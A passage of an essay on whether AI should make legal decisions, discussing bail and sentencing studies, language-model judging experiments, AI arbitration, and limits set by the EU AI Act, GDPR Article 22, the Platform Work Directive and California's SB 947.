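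Nobody knew what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers used the fact that some judges were much more lenient than others, although their cases were similar. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record. The program then "jailed" the riskiest of them until it had jailed as many people as a stricter judge. Those it left free missed court less often than those the stricter judges had released. In the full simulation, the program cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more missed dates. Caputo (2025) cites the study in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* as evidence that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges.

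In the simulation, however, the program made the decisions. Real courts give scores to judges, who can ignore them, and the results have been much less impressive.

- *Kentucky* made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson (2018) analysed more than a million cases and found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased.
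- *Virginia* gave judges scores for sentencing. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.
- *Dane County, Wisconsin*, ran a randomised trial in which the judge saw a score in some cases but not in others. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) found little overall effect on the decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. In a later analysis, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) found that the scores had not made the judge's decisions more accurate, and that the scores alone would have done worse than the judge.

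Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied judges who overruled an algorithm's bail recommendations in a large American city. About 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, but the other 10% did better. This counts against human review as a safeguard, since most of these judges added mistakes.

But it doesn't follow that the program should decide. The Wisconsin score is a simple checklist, so its failure is little evidence of how a more sophisticated program would do. Kleinberg's program succeeded in a simulation, but a county may buy a different product that doesn't work as well. The Virginia judges may not have been mistaken to be lenient towards young defendants, whom the score rated as high risk because of their age. Many people think that the young are less to blame for their crimes, and a score that only predicts reoffending doesn't take blame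 into account.

### Language models as appeal judges

Language models can read a case file and write an opinion, not just produce a score. Surveys suggest that most American federal judges already use AI tools in some way, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner. One appeals judge openly asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the answer did not determine the outcome.

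In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 federal judges, taken from a real war crimes case at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The four versions of the appeal varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Of these two factors, only precedent should legally affect the ruling. The judges' decisions depended on sympathy and hardly at all on precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and was hardly affected by sympathy, as were law students in an earlier version of the experiment.

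In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) then tried to make the model behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel would rule, and even told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

Their second experiment, published in 2026, used a case about a car accident in which the court had to choose between the laws of two states. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, had already tested the case on federal judges. Some judges had to apply a fixed rule, the law of the place where the accident happened, and others a flexible standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Judges given the fixed rule were less predictable than expected, and those given the flexible standard tended to follow the fixed rule. The newest models,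 including GPT-5, made no errors with either the rule or the standard.

The experiment counted any departure from the textbook answer as an error. A flexible standard exists partly to let judges depart from that answer, so some of their errors may have been legitimate. The question was also narrow and technical, the kind a busy judge might leave to a clerk. The experiment is good evidence that models can apply a settled rule to clear facts, but little evidence of how they would handle cases in which the witnesses disagree or the law is unsettled.

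In his lecture, Posner objected that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. This objection is a little hasty, since we may distrust students for never having run a trial rather than for following precedent. In their more careful paper, Posner and Saran ask whether a model that follows the law more accurately is a better or a worse judge, and conclude that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on questions that have "stumped scholars for centuries".

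The models' consistency also has limits. The second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, used a carefully written case, but a litigant could describe the same dispute in many ways. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested how models interpret legal texts and found that changing the format of the question could lead to very different conclusions. A model that gives a defendant the same sentence every time it receives the same prompt may still give a different one if his lawyer formats the file differently. The models' answers in the 2025 study also correlated only weakly or moderately with human judgements.

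### When nobody knows the right sentence

In Moor's terms, the standards for sentencing are fuzzier than those for bail. The purposes of a sentence, including punishment, deterrence, public safety and rehabilitation, often conflict, and there is no record to check whether a burglar deserved two years or three.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, a peer-reviewed paper accepted in 2026, compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. Since the correct sentence is unknown, the researchers used the judges' average as a benchmark, and every model deviated less from it than the judges did. They suggested that well-prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately than judges, and called their benchmark conservative.

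An example shows why this conclusion is too strong. Suppose five judges would give the same man 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8, and they deviate from it by 2.4 years on average. A program that always gives 10 years deviates by only 2, so it counts as more accurate. But nobody knows whether 8 years is the right sentence. If the right sentence is 6 years, the judges are wrong by 2.8 years on average and the program by 4, which makes the program less accurate.

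Consistency still matters. If two people with the same record commit the same crime in the same way and receive 4 and 12 years, at least one sentence is wrong, even if nobody can say which. Human judges also have biases that nobody would defend. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the order in which judges see the evidence can influence how they assess a criminal case. A program could expose differences in sentencing by showing a judge that her sentence is twice as long as usual, but it could not determine whether the usual sentence is just.

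Before setting a conditional limit for sentencing, lawmakers would therefore have to say what the program should be better at. Some models might already meet a standard of consistency in simple cases, but no experiment could show that a model or a human judge had met a standard of justice.

### Do people think a machine judge is unfair?

People's willingness to obey courts depends partly on whether they think the procedure is fair. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) asked ordinary people to rate the fairness of legal proceedings, and varied whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the parties had a hearing, and how easy the decision was to understand.

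Participants rated human judges as fairer. But the gap shrank when the AI held a hearing and gave a decision people could follow, and in some versions an AI proceeding seemed no less fair than a human one. Participants preferred human judges more because they expected them to be accurate and thorough than because they doubted whether the judge understood the litigant's point of view. Most of the public's objection therefore seems to be about how well AI judges would perform. These cases were imaginary, though, and someone facing ten years in prison might care more about whether the judge is human.

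### Reasons that someone can be held to

A court usually has to explain its decision to the person who loses. Caputo explains that American law similarly requires government agencies to give their true reasons for acting, not plausible justifications made up afterwards. Language models have trouble with this. Posner said in his lecture that they produce plausible arguments, but that it is not clear whether those arguments led to the decision.

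Judges also have trouble giving the true reasons for their decisions. When Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn first ran the war crimes experiment, they also collected the judges' written reasons. The judges wrote about precedent and policy but not about the defendant's personal characteristics, which had influenced their decisions far more. American juries decide whether a defendant is guilty, usually without giving reasons, so if a fair verdict required true reasons, most jury verdicts would be unfair.

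Eugene Volokh (2019) argued in *Chief Justice Robots* that we should evaluate an AI judge by its written opinions. He proposed that a panel compare opinions by a program and by several human judges without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if the panel finds its opinions at least as persuasive as the average human judge's. He chose persuasiveness rather than correctness because people disagree about which rulings are correct, and because we already choose and assess human judges largely by how well they persuade us. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a judge has feelings about justice, because the reader needs only a good argument.

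This is a reasonable test of whether a program can write opinions, but a poor test of whether it should decide cases. A capable program could probably write equally persuasive opinions for the landlord and the tenant. The panel would approve of both, and we still wouldn't know which one to enforce. Posner preferred people for such close calls, saying, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

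His remark suggests a better version of the argument from reasons. A judge who lets a tenant stay in her home because the notice was a day late has committed herself to that reason. Lawyers will quote her ruling in later cases, and she will have to follow it or explain why she won't. An appeal court may also overturn it. If she takes bribes, she can lose her job and go to prison.

A legal system could apply some of the same checks to a program. An appeal court could overturn its rulings when the reasons were bad, and engineers could rerun a case with only the defendant's name changed, which nobody can do with a judge. So whether a program can give consistent and checkable reasons depends mostly on how well it performs. But even a perfect program would not meet the demand that somebody answer personally for sending a man to prison. A minister who approved the program could answer for it in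 general, but not for its decision in that man's case.

### Mercy

Suppose a man who has drunk three glasses of wine drives his badly bleeding neighbour to hospital because no ambulance is available. He has clearly broken the law. Many judges would look for a way to be lenient, perhaps by reading a defence generously or imposing the lightest possible sentence. A judge who behaved like GPT-4o in the war crimes case might mention his good intentions but not let them affect the ruling.

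The summary that Posner and Saran published describes such departures from the rules as an essential part of judging rather than a flaw. Claude wrote most of it, and its human editors marked their own additions. Claude suggested that AI might be valuable in cases that call for strict application of the rules, and the editors added that they doubted there were many such cases.

However, the sympathy in their experiment is an unattractive example of mercy, because the judges treated one war crimes defendant better than another on the basis of facts that had nothing to do with the crime. A judge who is lenient to people she finds appealing is harsher on everyone else, and defendants with expensive lawyers are more likely to seem appealing. Outside observers may be unable to tell mercy from favouritism.

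The argument also depends on what mercy means. If it means recognising when a rule would have an absurd or cruel result, it is a skill, and later models may learn it. If it means that someone who is entitled to punish chooses not to, then a program that shortens sentences in certain circumstances is only applying a more complicated rule, however well it performs.

Even this second account would let a machine set a sentence, provided that a person could reduce it afterwards, as presidents and governors already do with pardons. The danger is that one official would have thousands of sentences to review and would show mercy to hardly anyone.

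### Who gave the machine its power?

Under Article 101 of Italy's constitution, courts administer justice in the name of the people, and judges are subject only to the law. A judge's power to imprison people comes from a public appointment under rules that citizens can change. A chatbot may have more legal knowledge than the judge, but, in Moor's terms, nobody has given it the judge's power, and the judge has no right to transfer that power.

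This objection is conclusive against a judge who secretly lets a chatbot decide her cases, but much weaker against a parliament that openly gives a program the power to decide parking fines. The program would then have a kind of democratic mandate, which voters could withdraw.

An AI judge's independence would still be a worry. American federal judges serve for life, and Congress may not cut their pay, so the government cannot punish them for ruling against it. A program depends on whoever supplies and updates it, and the government is a party to every criminal case. The choice of model can also decide the result. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, an experiment described in an article from Vanderbilt Law School, researchers collected 158,388 answers from five models on whether to break a contract when a better opportunity came along and the other side could be fully compensated. In the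 basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. An official choosing between these two models would in effect be choosing the rule of contract law for such cases. Outsiders might also interfere. At a panel reported by Harvard Law School, one speaker cited research suggesting that someone could plant false information in models' training data for as little as $60.

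A parliament could try to solve these problems by fixing one version of the program, publishing its tests and giving an independent body control over updates. These would be very demanding conditions for delegation.

In "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020), Aziz Huq considered several possible grounds for such a right, including accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and harm to third parties. He concluded that none of them justified a general right. He preferred a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which a court could enforce and which would deal directly with discrimination and unfair procedure. His argument is convincing for parking fines and tax assessments, where the human making the decision is often a hurried clerk. It is less convincing for criminal punishment, where the state's claim to act for the public matters most and a convicted person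 may spend years in prison.

A right to a human decision can also keep people waiting. In 2020 an Italian civil case took an estimated 674 days in the first court alone, compared with a European median of 237, according to the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice. A worker owed three months' wages may prefer a fairly good decision in a week to a judge's decision in two years. For bail, asymmetric delegation could reduce the delay, because only detention would have to wait for a judge. That would not work in the worker's case, because anything a program awarded him would come from his employer.

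### Arbitration by consent

Consent is a useful test of these arguments. If two companies can make machine judgment acceptable by agreeing to it, the objection is to the state imposing it on people rather than to machine judgment itself.

Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a private body that settles disputes outside court, has offered an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes between two parties. It decides from documents, without a hearing. According to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), developers trained it on more than 1,500 of the association's past awards, and both sides must opt in. If one side refuses, the case goes to an ordinary arbitrator.

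The parties first send in their arguments and evidence. The AI summarises them, and each side can correct the summary. The AI then analyses the claims, applies the law and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says that "no case is decided solely by AI" and that the award remains the human arbitrator's. It reports 20–25% faster resolution and savings of at least 35% in early testing.

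The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, describe the division of labour a little differently. The parties consent to let the AI "make a preliminary decision", which a person then reviews, validates and finalises. That person's role could be a real decision or a nominal review. Gorer's *AI Arbitration* (2026) points out that the arbitrator may reject the AI's analysis. Brodies' *Could AI Adjudicators Become A Reality?* (2026) adds that she can examine everything the AI had access to, which puts her in much the same position as a traditional decision maker.

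But the arbitrator begins with a finished draft, so automation bias is a danger, and she has a commercial reason to be quick, since the service is supposed to save money. Neither the consent clause nor the association's published answers set a minimum review time or state how often arbitrators change the result. The parties never see the draft, so they cannot tell whether she changed anything. According to Mondaq, the AI also selects her from the association's list. The association could address much of this by publishing how often arbitrators depart from the draft, or by having them record a provisional view before they read it.

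There may be little to publish so far. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AI arbitrator had not produced any awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. Construction firms' reluctance is notable because they are used to arbitration and have money at stake rather than their freedom. But the product is new and may just need time.

The same reliance on AI looks different when the parties have not consented to it. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant asked an American court to cancel an award because the arbitrator had allegedly "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without reaching that question, according to Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration*. A Canadian court did set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI, according to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line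 Questions*. The parties in such cases expected a person to decide and did not get one. Firms that choose the AAA's process know what they are getting, and it is hard to see whom they wrong.

The example supports the view that machine judgment is not always wrong in itself. But the parties must really consent to it. Companies can agree to the AI arbitrator either in a contract clause or after a dispute arises. If such clauses spread to standard contracts, a small builder might agree to let a machine make the preliminary decision without having read the clause.

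Criminal defendants are in an even worse position. Suppose a prosecutor offers a man in jail a choice between an AI trial next week and a human trial in 14 months. If he is innocent and has children at home, he may well choose the AI, but his consent would mainly reflect how badly he wanted to get out.

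## What European Union law forbids

Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the European Union (EU), which chose binding rules for AI, with most other regulators, which have responded with ethics guidelines and recommendations. Three EU laws limit what machines may do to people. Article 5 of the AI Act bans a list of practices. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive requires a human to make certain decisions about people who find their work through an app.

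Suppose a food delivery company manages its couriers with software. Article 5 of the AI Act forbids the company from using AI to infer from a courier's voice that she is angry, even if no manager acts on the result. Article 22 of the GDPR would normally prevent the software from cutting her pay by itself, though her consent might make that lawful. Under Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive, a person must decide whether to close her account, even if she consents to an automated decision.

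### Ten banned practices

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) is commonly called the AI Act. Its first eight bans have been in force since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Lawmakers added two more in July 2026.

| Banned practice | What narrows the ban |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | The technique must distort their behaviour and be reasonably likely to cause significant harm |
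| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | The same |
| Social scoring | The score must lead to one of two kinds of unfair treatment |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | The prediction must rest solely on profiling or personality |
| Scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database | The scraping must be untargeted |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses remain legal |
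| Using biometric data to infer race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data remains legal |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Police may use it for certain searches and serious threats |
| Generating realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent | Developers of general tools comply if their safeguards are adequate |
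| Generating child sexual abuse material | The same, with a defence for lawful work such as criminal investigations |

Few of these bans reserve a decision for humans. The bans on manipulation and scraping, for instance, are not meant to leave those tasks to people. But most of the bans apply however accurate the system is. *Chapter II*, an independent online guide to the Act, says that no assessment, documentation or consent can make a banned practice lawful, but this holds only if the practice meets the whole definition, and the definitions contain many conditions. The ban on sexual images, for example, does not apply if the person shown has consented.

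### Social scoring

Article 5 bans AI systems that score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, is out of proportion to what the person did, or occurs in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. The ban covers companies as well as governments.

Suppose a city scores its residents on library fines, parking tickets and complaints from neighbours, then refuses nursery places to families with low scores. This would be illegal because those records have nothing to do with nursery places. It would be illegal even if the score predicted very accurately which parents would pay their nursery fees late. A public landlord that refuses a second flat to someone who wrecked the first is much less likely to break the law, since the information comes from the same setting and the response may be proportionate.

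According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a welfare agency would break the rule if it estimated the risk of fraud from facts with no apparent connection to fraud, such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse. It could still use relevant information it had collected lawfully.

The ban applies even if an official reads the score and makes the decision herself, so it concerns what the state may do with information about people rather than whether it may delegate decisions to machines. The score's accuracy still matters somewhat, because an agency will find it harder to call its treatment of someone "justified" if the score is usually wrong.

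### Predicting crime from a profile

The ban on crime prediction is closer to the parole example. It covers AI that assesses a person's risk of committing an offence "based solely on" profiling or on the person's traits. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from personal data. The Act's preamble lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car as facts that cannot justify suspicion on their own.

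Suppose 100 of a city's 100,000 adults will commit a burglary next year. A program flags 500 people based on their age, address and debts, and 60 of them are among the future burglars. The program is wrong about the other 440, or 88% of those it flagged, which is reason enough to distrust it. The preamble's objection, however, is that the presumption of innocence entitles people to have others judge them on their actual behaviour. None of the 500 has done anything yet, including the 60, so a more accurate program would not meet this objection. The objection is one of the clearest in EU law that does not depend on how well a program performs.

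The word "solely" narrows the ban. Police may use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. They may also use it to predict which streets will have burglaries, as long as they do not profile individuals. The Act regulates, but does not ban, tools that assess the risk of reoffending "not solely" from a profile. A parole score that draws on a prisoner's convictions is probably one of these tools.

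A police force might try to escape the ban by adding one weak fact to a profile, such as a neighbour's vague complaint. The exception seems to rule this out, because the human assessment must already rest on facts about a crime before the software supports it. Courts could sensibly apply this by asking whether the facts would justify the suspicion if nobody had seen the score.

### Live facial recognition

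A live facial recognition system compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted or missing people. Article 5 bans police from using it in publicly accessible places, except where strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding missing people or specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
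- locating a suspect in an offence on a fixed list, which includes murder, rape and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

Even then, the police may use it only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They must assess the effects on fundamental rights and get permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without permission but must ask for it within 24 hours, and if permission is refused they must stop and delete the data. No decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone may rest solely on the system's output. The exceptions apply only in countries that choose to pass a law allowing them.

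The preamble gives two reasons for these restrictions, and better technology would remove only one of them, the risk of false matches. At a station with 200,000 passengers a day, a system that wrongly matches one face in 10,000 would produce 20 false alerts a day. If one wanted person passed through daily and the system recognised him 90% of the time, only about one alert in 23 would be right. If engineers cut false matches to one in 10 million faces, about 98% of alerts would be right. The other reason is the concern that people who feel constantly watched will stop going to demonstrations, and a system that never misses a face would add to that concern. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance had the same structure.

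The ban covers only systems used live or with a short delay. Police who record a crowd and search the footage later face looser rules, although the prospect of being identified a week later may deter someone from attending a demonstration just as much. The Act also bans only police use of live systems, so European companies may still build them and sell them abroad.

### The bans that start in December 2026

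The European Union added the two newest bans in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package. They apply from 2 December 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*). The regulation's preamble describes non-consensual sexual images as a form of sexual violence that AI makes possible on a large scale.

For companies that sell AI systems, the bans depend on what the system is made for. An app made for undressing people in photographs is illegal whatever safeguards it has, unless it is for use with the consent of the people shown. A general image generator is illegal only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These might include removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse,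 or filtering its output. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

Developers can sell a general image generator if it refuses reliably enough to make such images. The ban is much stricter for businesses and others who use AI professionally, because they break the law if they set out to make such images, even with a lawful tool. It does not cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes, though they may be breaking other laws, including criminal law.

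### Fines

A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million.

Authorities have had the power to impose these fines since August 2025, but none appears to have announced one under Article 5 by late November 2026. This doesn't prove that everyone complies, since according to the July regulation, member states were late in setting up the authorities that enforce the Act. Some of the banned conduct was already illegal. In 2024, for example, the Dutch data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million under the GDPR for its database of scraped faces.

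### Decisions by a machine alone

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people "the right not to be subject to" a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human involvement. The right would not cover something as minor as a film recommendation.

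A machine may still decide alone in three cases: if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person gives explicit consent. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

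None of the exceptions depends on how accurate the program is. A lender may use a poor program if it has the customer's valid consent and follows the GDPR's other rules, but it may not use even a highly accurate one if no exception applies.

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22 is a ban or only a right to object. Suppose a lender's program rejects 10,000 applicants and 50 of them object. If the article is only a right to object, the lender must reconsider those 50 cases. If it is a ban, all 10,000 decisions were illegal unless an exception applied.

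European data protection authorities treated the article as a ban on automated decisions rather than a right to object to them, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, agreed on 7 December 2023. The wording favours a right to object, since the article refers to "the right" and is in the chapter on individuals' rights. A parallel directive on police and criminal justice requires states to have such decisions "prohibited", so lawmakers could have written an explicit ban here too. But the consent exception would then make little sense, because companies would hardly need consent for decisions that were lawful until somebody objected. A right to object would also be of little use to applicants who never learn that a program rejected them.

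### When a score is the decision

The 2023 case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

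The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led the lender to refuse a loan. The Court also wanted applicants to be able to demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which understood the scoring method. If the score counted only as preparation, they could turn only to the lender, which was responsible for the decision but usually did not understand the method.

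The ruling matters well beyond credit because it depends on how a decision is made in practice rather than on who signs it. A company cannot make a machine's decision count as decision support just by placing a clerk at the end of the process. In a 2025 case about a woman refused a mobile phone contract, the Court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

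The Court did not specify what counts as "strongly". If a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, its loan officers may be following the score, or they may be independently reaching the same conclusion from payslips, because people with low scores often have low incomes. The refusal rate alone does not show which. A better test would be to hide the score from the officers in some cases and see whether their decisions changed, but the ruling does not require banks to do this.

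### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite the article. The new version would no longer be worded as a right and would instead allow a machine to decide alone only where one of the three exceptions applies. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

The second change is more important. At present, a lender struggles to argue that automation is "necessary" if a clerk could easily assess the applications. Under the proposal, the availability of a clerk would no longer matter, so instant automated loans would clearly be legal, and customers would keep the right to human intervention afterwards. The Commission presents the change as a clarification, but it would considerably weaken the limit for anyone who needs a contract with a bank or an insurer.

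The regulation the EU adopted in July 2026 covers only the AI half of the Commission's package and leaves Article 22 unchanged. The Parliament and the Council do not appear to have adopted the other half.

### Only a person may close the account

Some platforms have used software to suspend or dismiss workers, and Article 22 has helped a few of those workers. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its systems detected possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their review was little more than symbolic and treated the closures as automated decisions.

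The Platform Work Directive of 2024 makes that argument unnecessary. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's contract or account, or to do something equally harmful, "shall be taken by a human being". The rule protects the self-employed as well as employees. It has no exception for consent, contracts or accurate software, so it comes closer to a no-go zone than anything in Article 22.

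Article 10(5) requires a person only for decisions that harm a courier, so software may still open her account, offer her jobs and award her a bonus. A platform could try to avoid this requirement by keeping her account open but sending her no orders. The article's wording on equal harm may cover this, but a court would probably have to decide.

The rule can delay urgent suspensions. If three passengers report within an hour that a driver is drunk, software could suspend him in seconds, while a person might take 20 minutes to open the file. But a large platform can afford to have staff on duty at night, and a driver who loses his income over false reports may wait much longer for someone to correct the mistake.

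The directive also requires platforms to have enough staff with the competence, training and authority to override the software, and to protect them from dismissal for doing so. Workers can demand written reasons for a decision and request a review, to which the platform must reply within two weeks. These provisions matter because human reviewers often fail to correct the software's mistakes.

A directive binds governments, which must turn it into national law, in this case by 2 December 2026. If a government misses the deadline, a courier generally cannot use the directive in court against a private platform and has to rely on Article 22 until the national law is passed.

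### California's law on dismissal

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on the same subject, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. The "No Robo Bosses Act" takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Its supporters appealed partly to principle. In a California State Senate press release, the union leader Lorena Gonzalez said the governor could "protect the dignity of work" by signing it.

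| | Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | People who work through platforms, employed or self-employed | Employees in general, but not independent contractors |
| Which decisions | Restricting, suspending or ending a contract or account, and anything equally harmful | Discipline and dismissal |
| What the employer must do | Have a human being make the decision | Not rely solely on software; if relying on it primarily, have a person corroborate its output |
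| Exceptions | None for consent or accuracy | Some union contracts that expressly waive the law |

The Californian rule is more specific about what the reviewer must do. A person must check the software's output against the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the worker that it relied primarily on software.

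TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) says that reviewers must provide their own evidence, but this overstates the requirement. Suppose a faulty scanner records that a warehouse worker was idle for three hours, and the software recommends dismissing him. A manager who opens the scanner's log will see the same three hours. She has then checked the underlying data and, on a generous reading, corroborated it, even though it is wrong. Talking to the worker would probably have revealed the error.

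The penalty may also be too small to worry a large employer. A violation can bring a civil penalty of $500, although the state's Labor Commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

In 2025, Newsom vetoed a broader bill that would also have covered hiring, promotion, job assignments and independent contractors. According to HR Dive, he objected to "overly broad restrictions" and to notices for "even the most innocuous tools". The narrower law leaves out most gig drivers, whom the directive was written to protect, but it covers nurses, warehouse staff and office workers. The directive covers those workers only if they work through a platform. Otherwise, in Europe, they depend on Article 22.

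The same package of California laws bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026).

### Why the AI Act does not ban AI judges

Neither Article 5 nor the Global Call's list includes Weizenbaum's example of a computer acting as a judge. The AI Act classes several kinds of system as "high-risk", including those that help courts establish facts and apply the law, those that decide who gets welfare benefits, and those that select job applicants. Companies may sell these systems, but they must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, test for accuracy and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Under the Act, these people should also be made aware of automation bias.

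According to the July regulation's preamble, the requirements for high-risk systems address bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, weak security and lack of transparency. These concerns all depend entirely or mostly on how well a system performs, so they support a conditional limit. Article 5, by contrast, is meant for practices that are particularly abusive or contradict the EU's values. Lawmakers evidently thought that a program for sorting job applications could be good or bad, but saw no point in looking for a good version of social scoring.

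There are also practical reasons. The Act rests on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, which suits rules for products better than rules about who may be a judge. Automation can help people, for instance by paying a benefit in a day instead of a month. Some uses of a high-risk system may still be illegal, because Article 22 continues to apply and a country may go further, as Italy has done for its judges.

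The preamble to the AI Act says that AI should not replace judges and that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". But a preamble only guides the interpretation of a law, and no article of the Act bans AI from making that decision.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what the high-risk rules might and might not achieve. The tax authority used a risk model that treated foreign nationality as a reason for suspicion, and the authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. Proper tests would probably have exposed the model's bias against foreign nationals, but they would not have changed the authority's policy, set and enforced by people, of demanding back whole years of benefits over small errors.

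These conditions mostly do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the July regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those used in courts, welfare and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Models already on the market by the new date can generally stay there without meeting the requirements, as long as their design does not change significantly. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the delay makes people wait longer for important safeguards. The objection is fair, because the conditions do little to limit the use of AI until someone has to meet them.

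### Too many exceptions or too many bans?

Digital rights groups say that the exceptions defeat the bans, and live facial recognition is their best example. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government can describe a great deal as national security. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament restricted Pride marches and allowed police to identify participants with facial recognition. Attending a forbidden march is not on the list of serious offences, so live use would be illegal. But police who took photographs and searched them later could argue that only the looser rules applied.

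Other critics say the bans are too broad and too vague. The Commission's guidelines on the first eight run to about 140 pages and are not binding. The ban on reading emotions at work has no exception for consent, so a call centre may not use a voice analysis tool to track its employees' moods, even if the tool works well and every employee agrees. Police can argue that four years is an arbitrary threshold, and that a stalking victim has as much reason as a robbery victim to want the offender found.

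The complaint about breadth is not a strong objection to Article 5 as a whole. Most companies never wanted to do what it bans. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had called for lighter regulation, said in September 2025 that the bans had taken effect without major complications, and he directed his criticism at the high-risk rules. The lack of a consent exception at work can also be defended, because an employee whose manager asks for permission to analyse her voice may not feel free to refuse.

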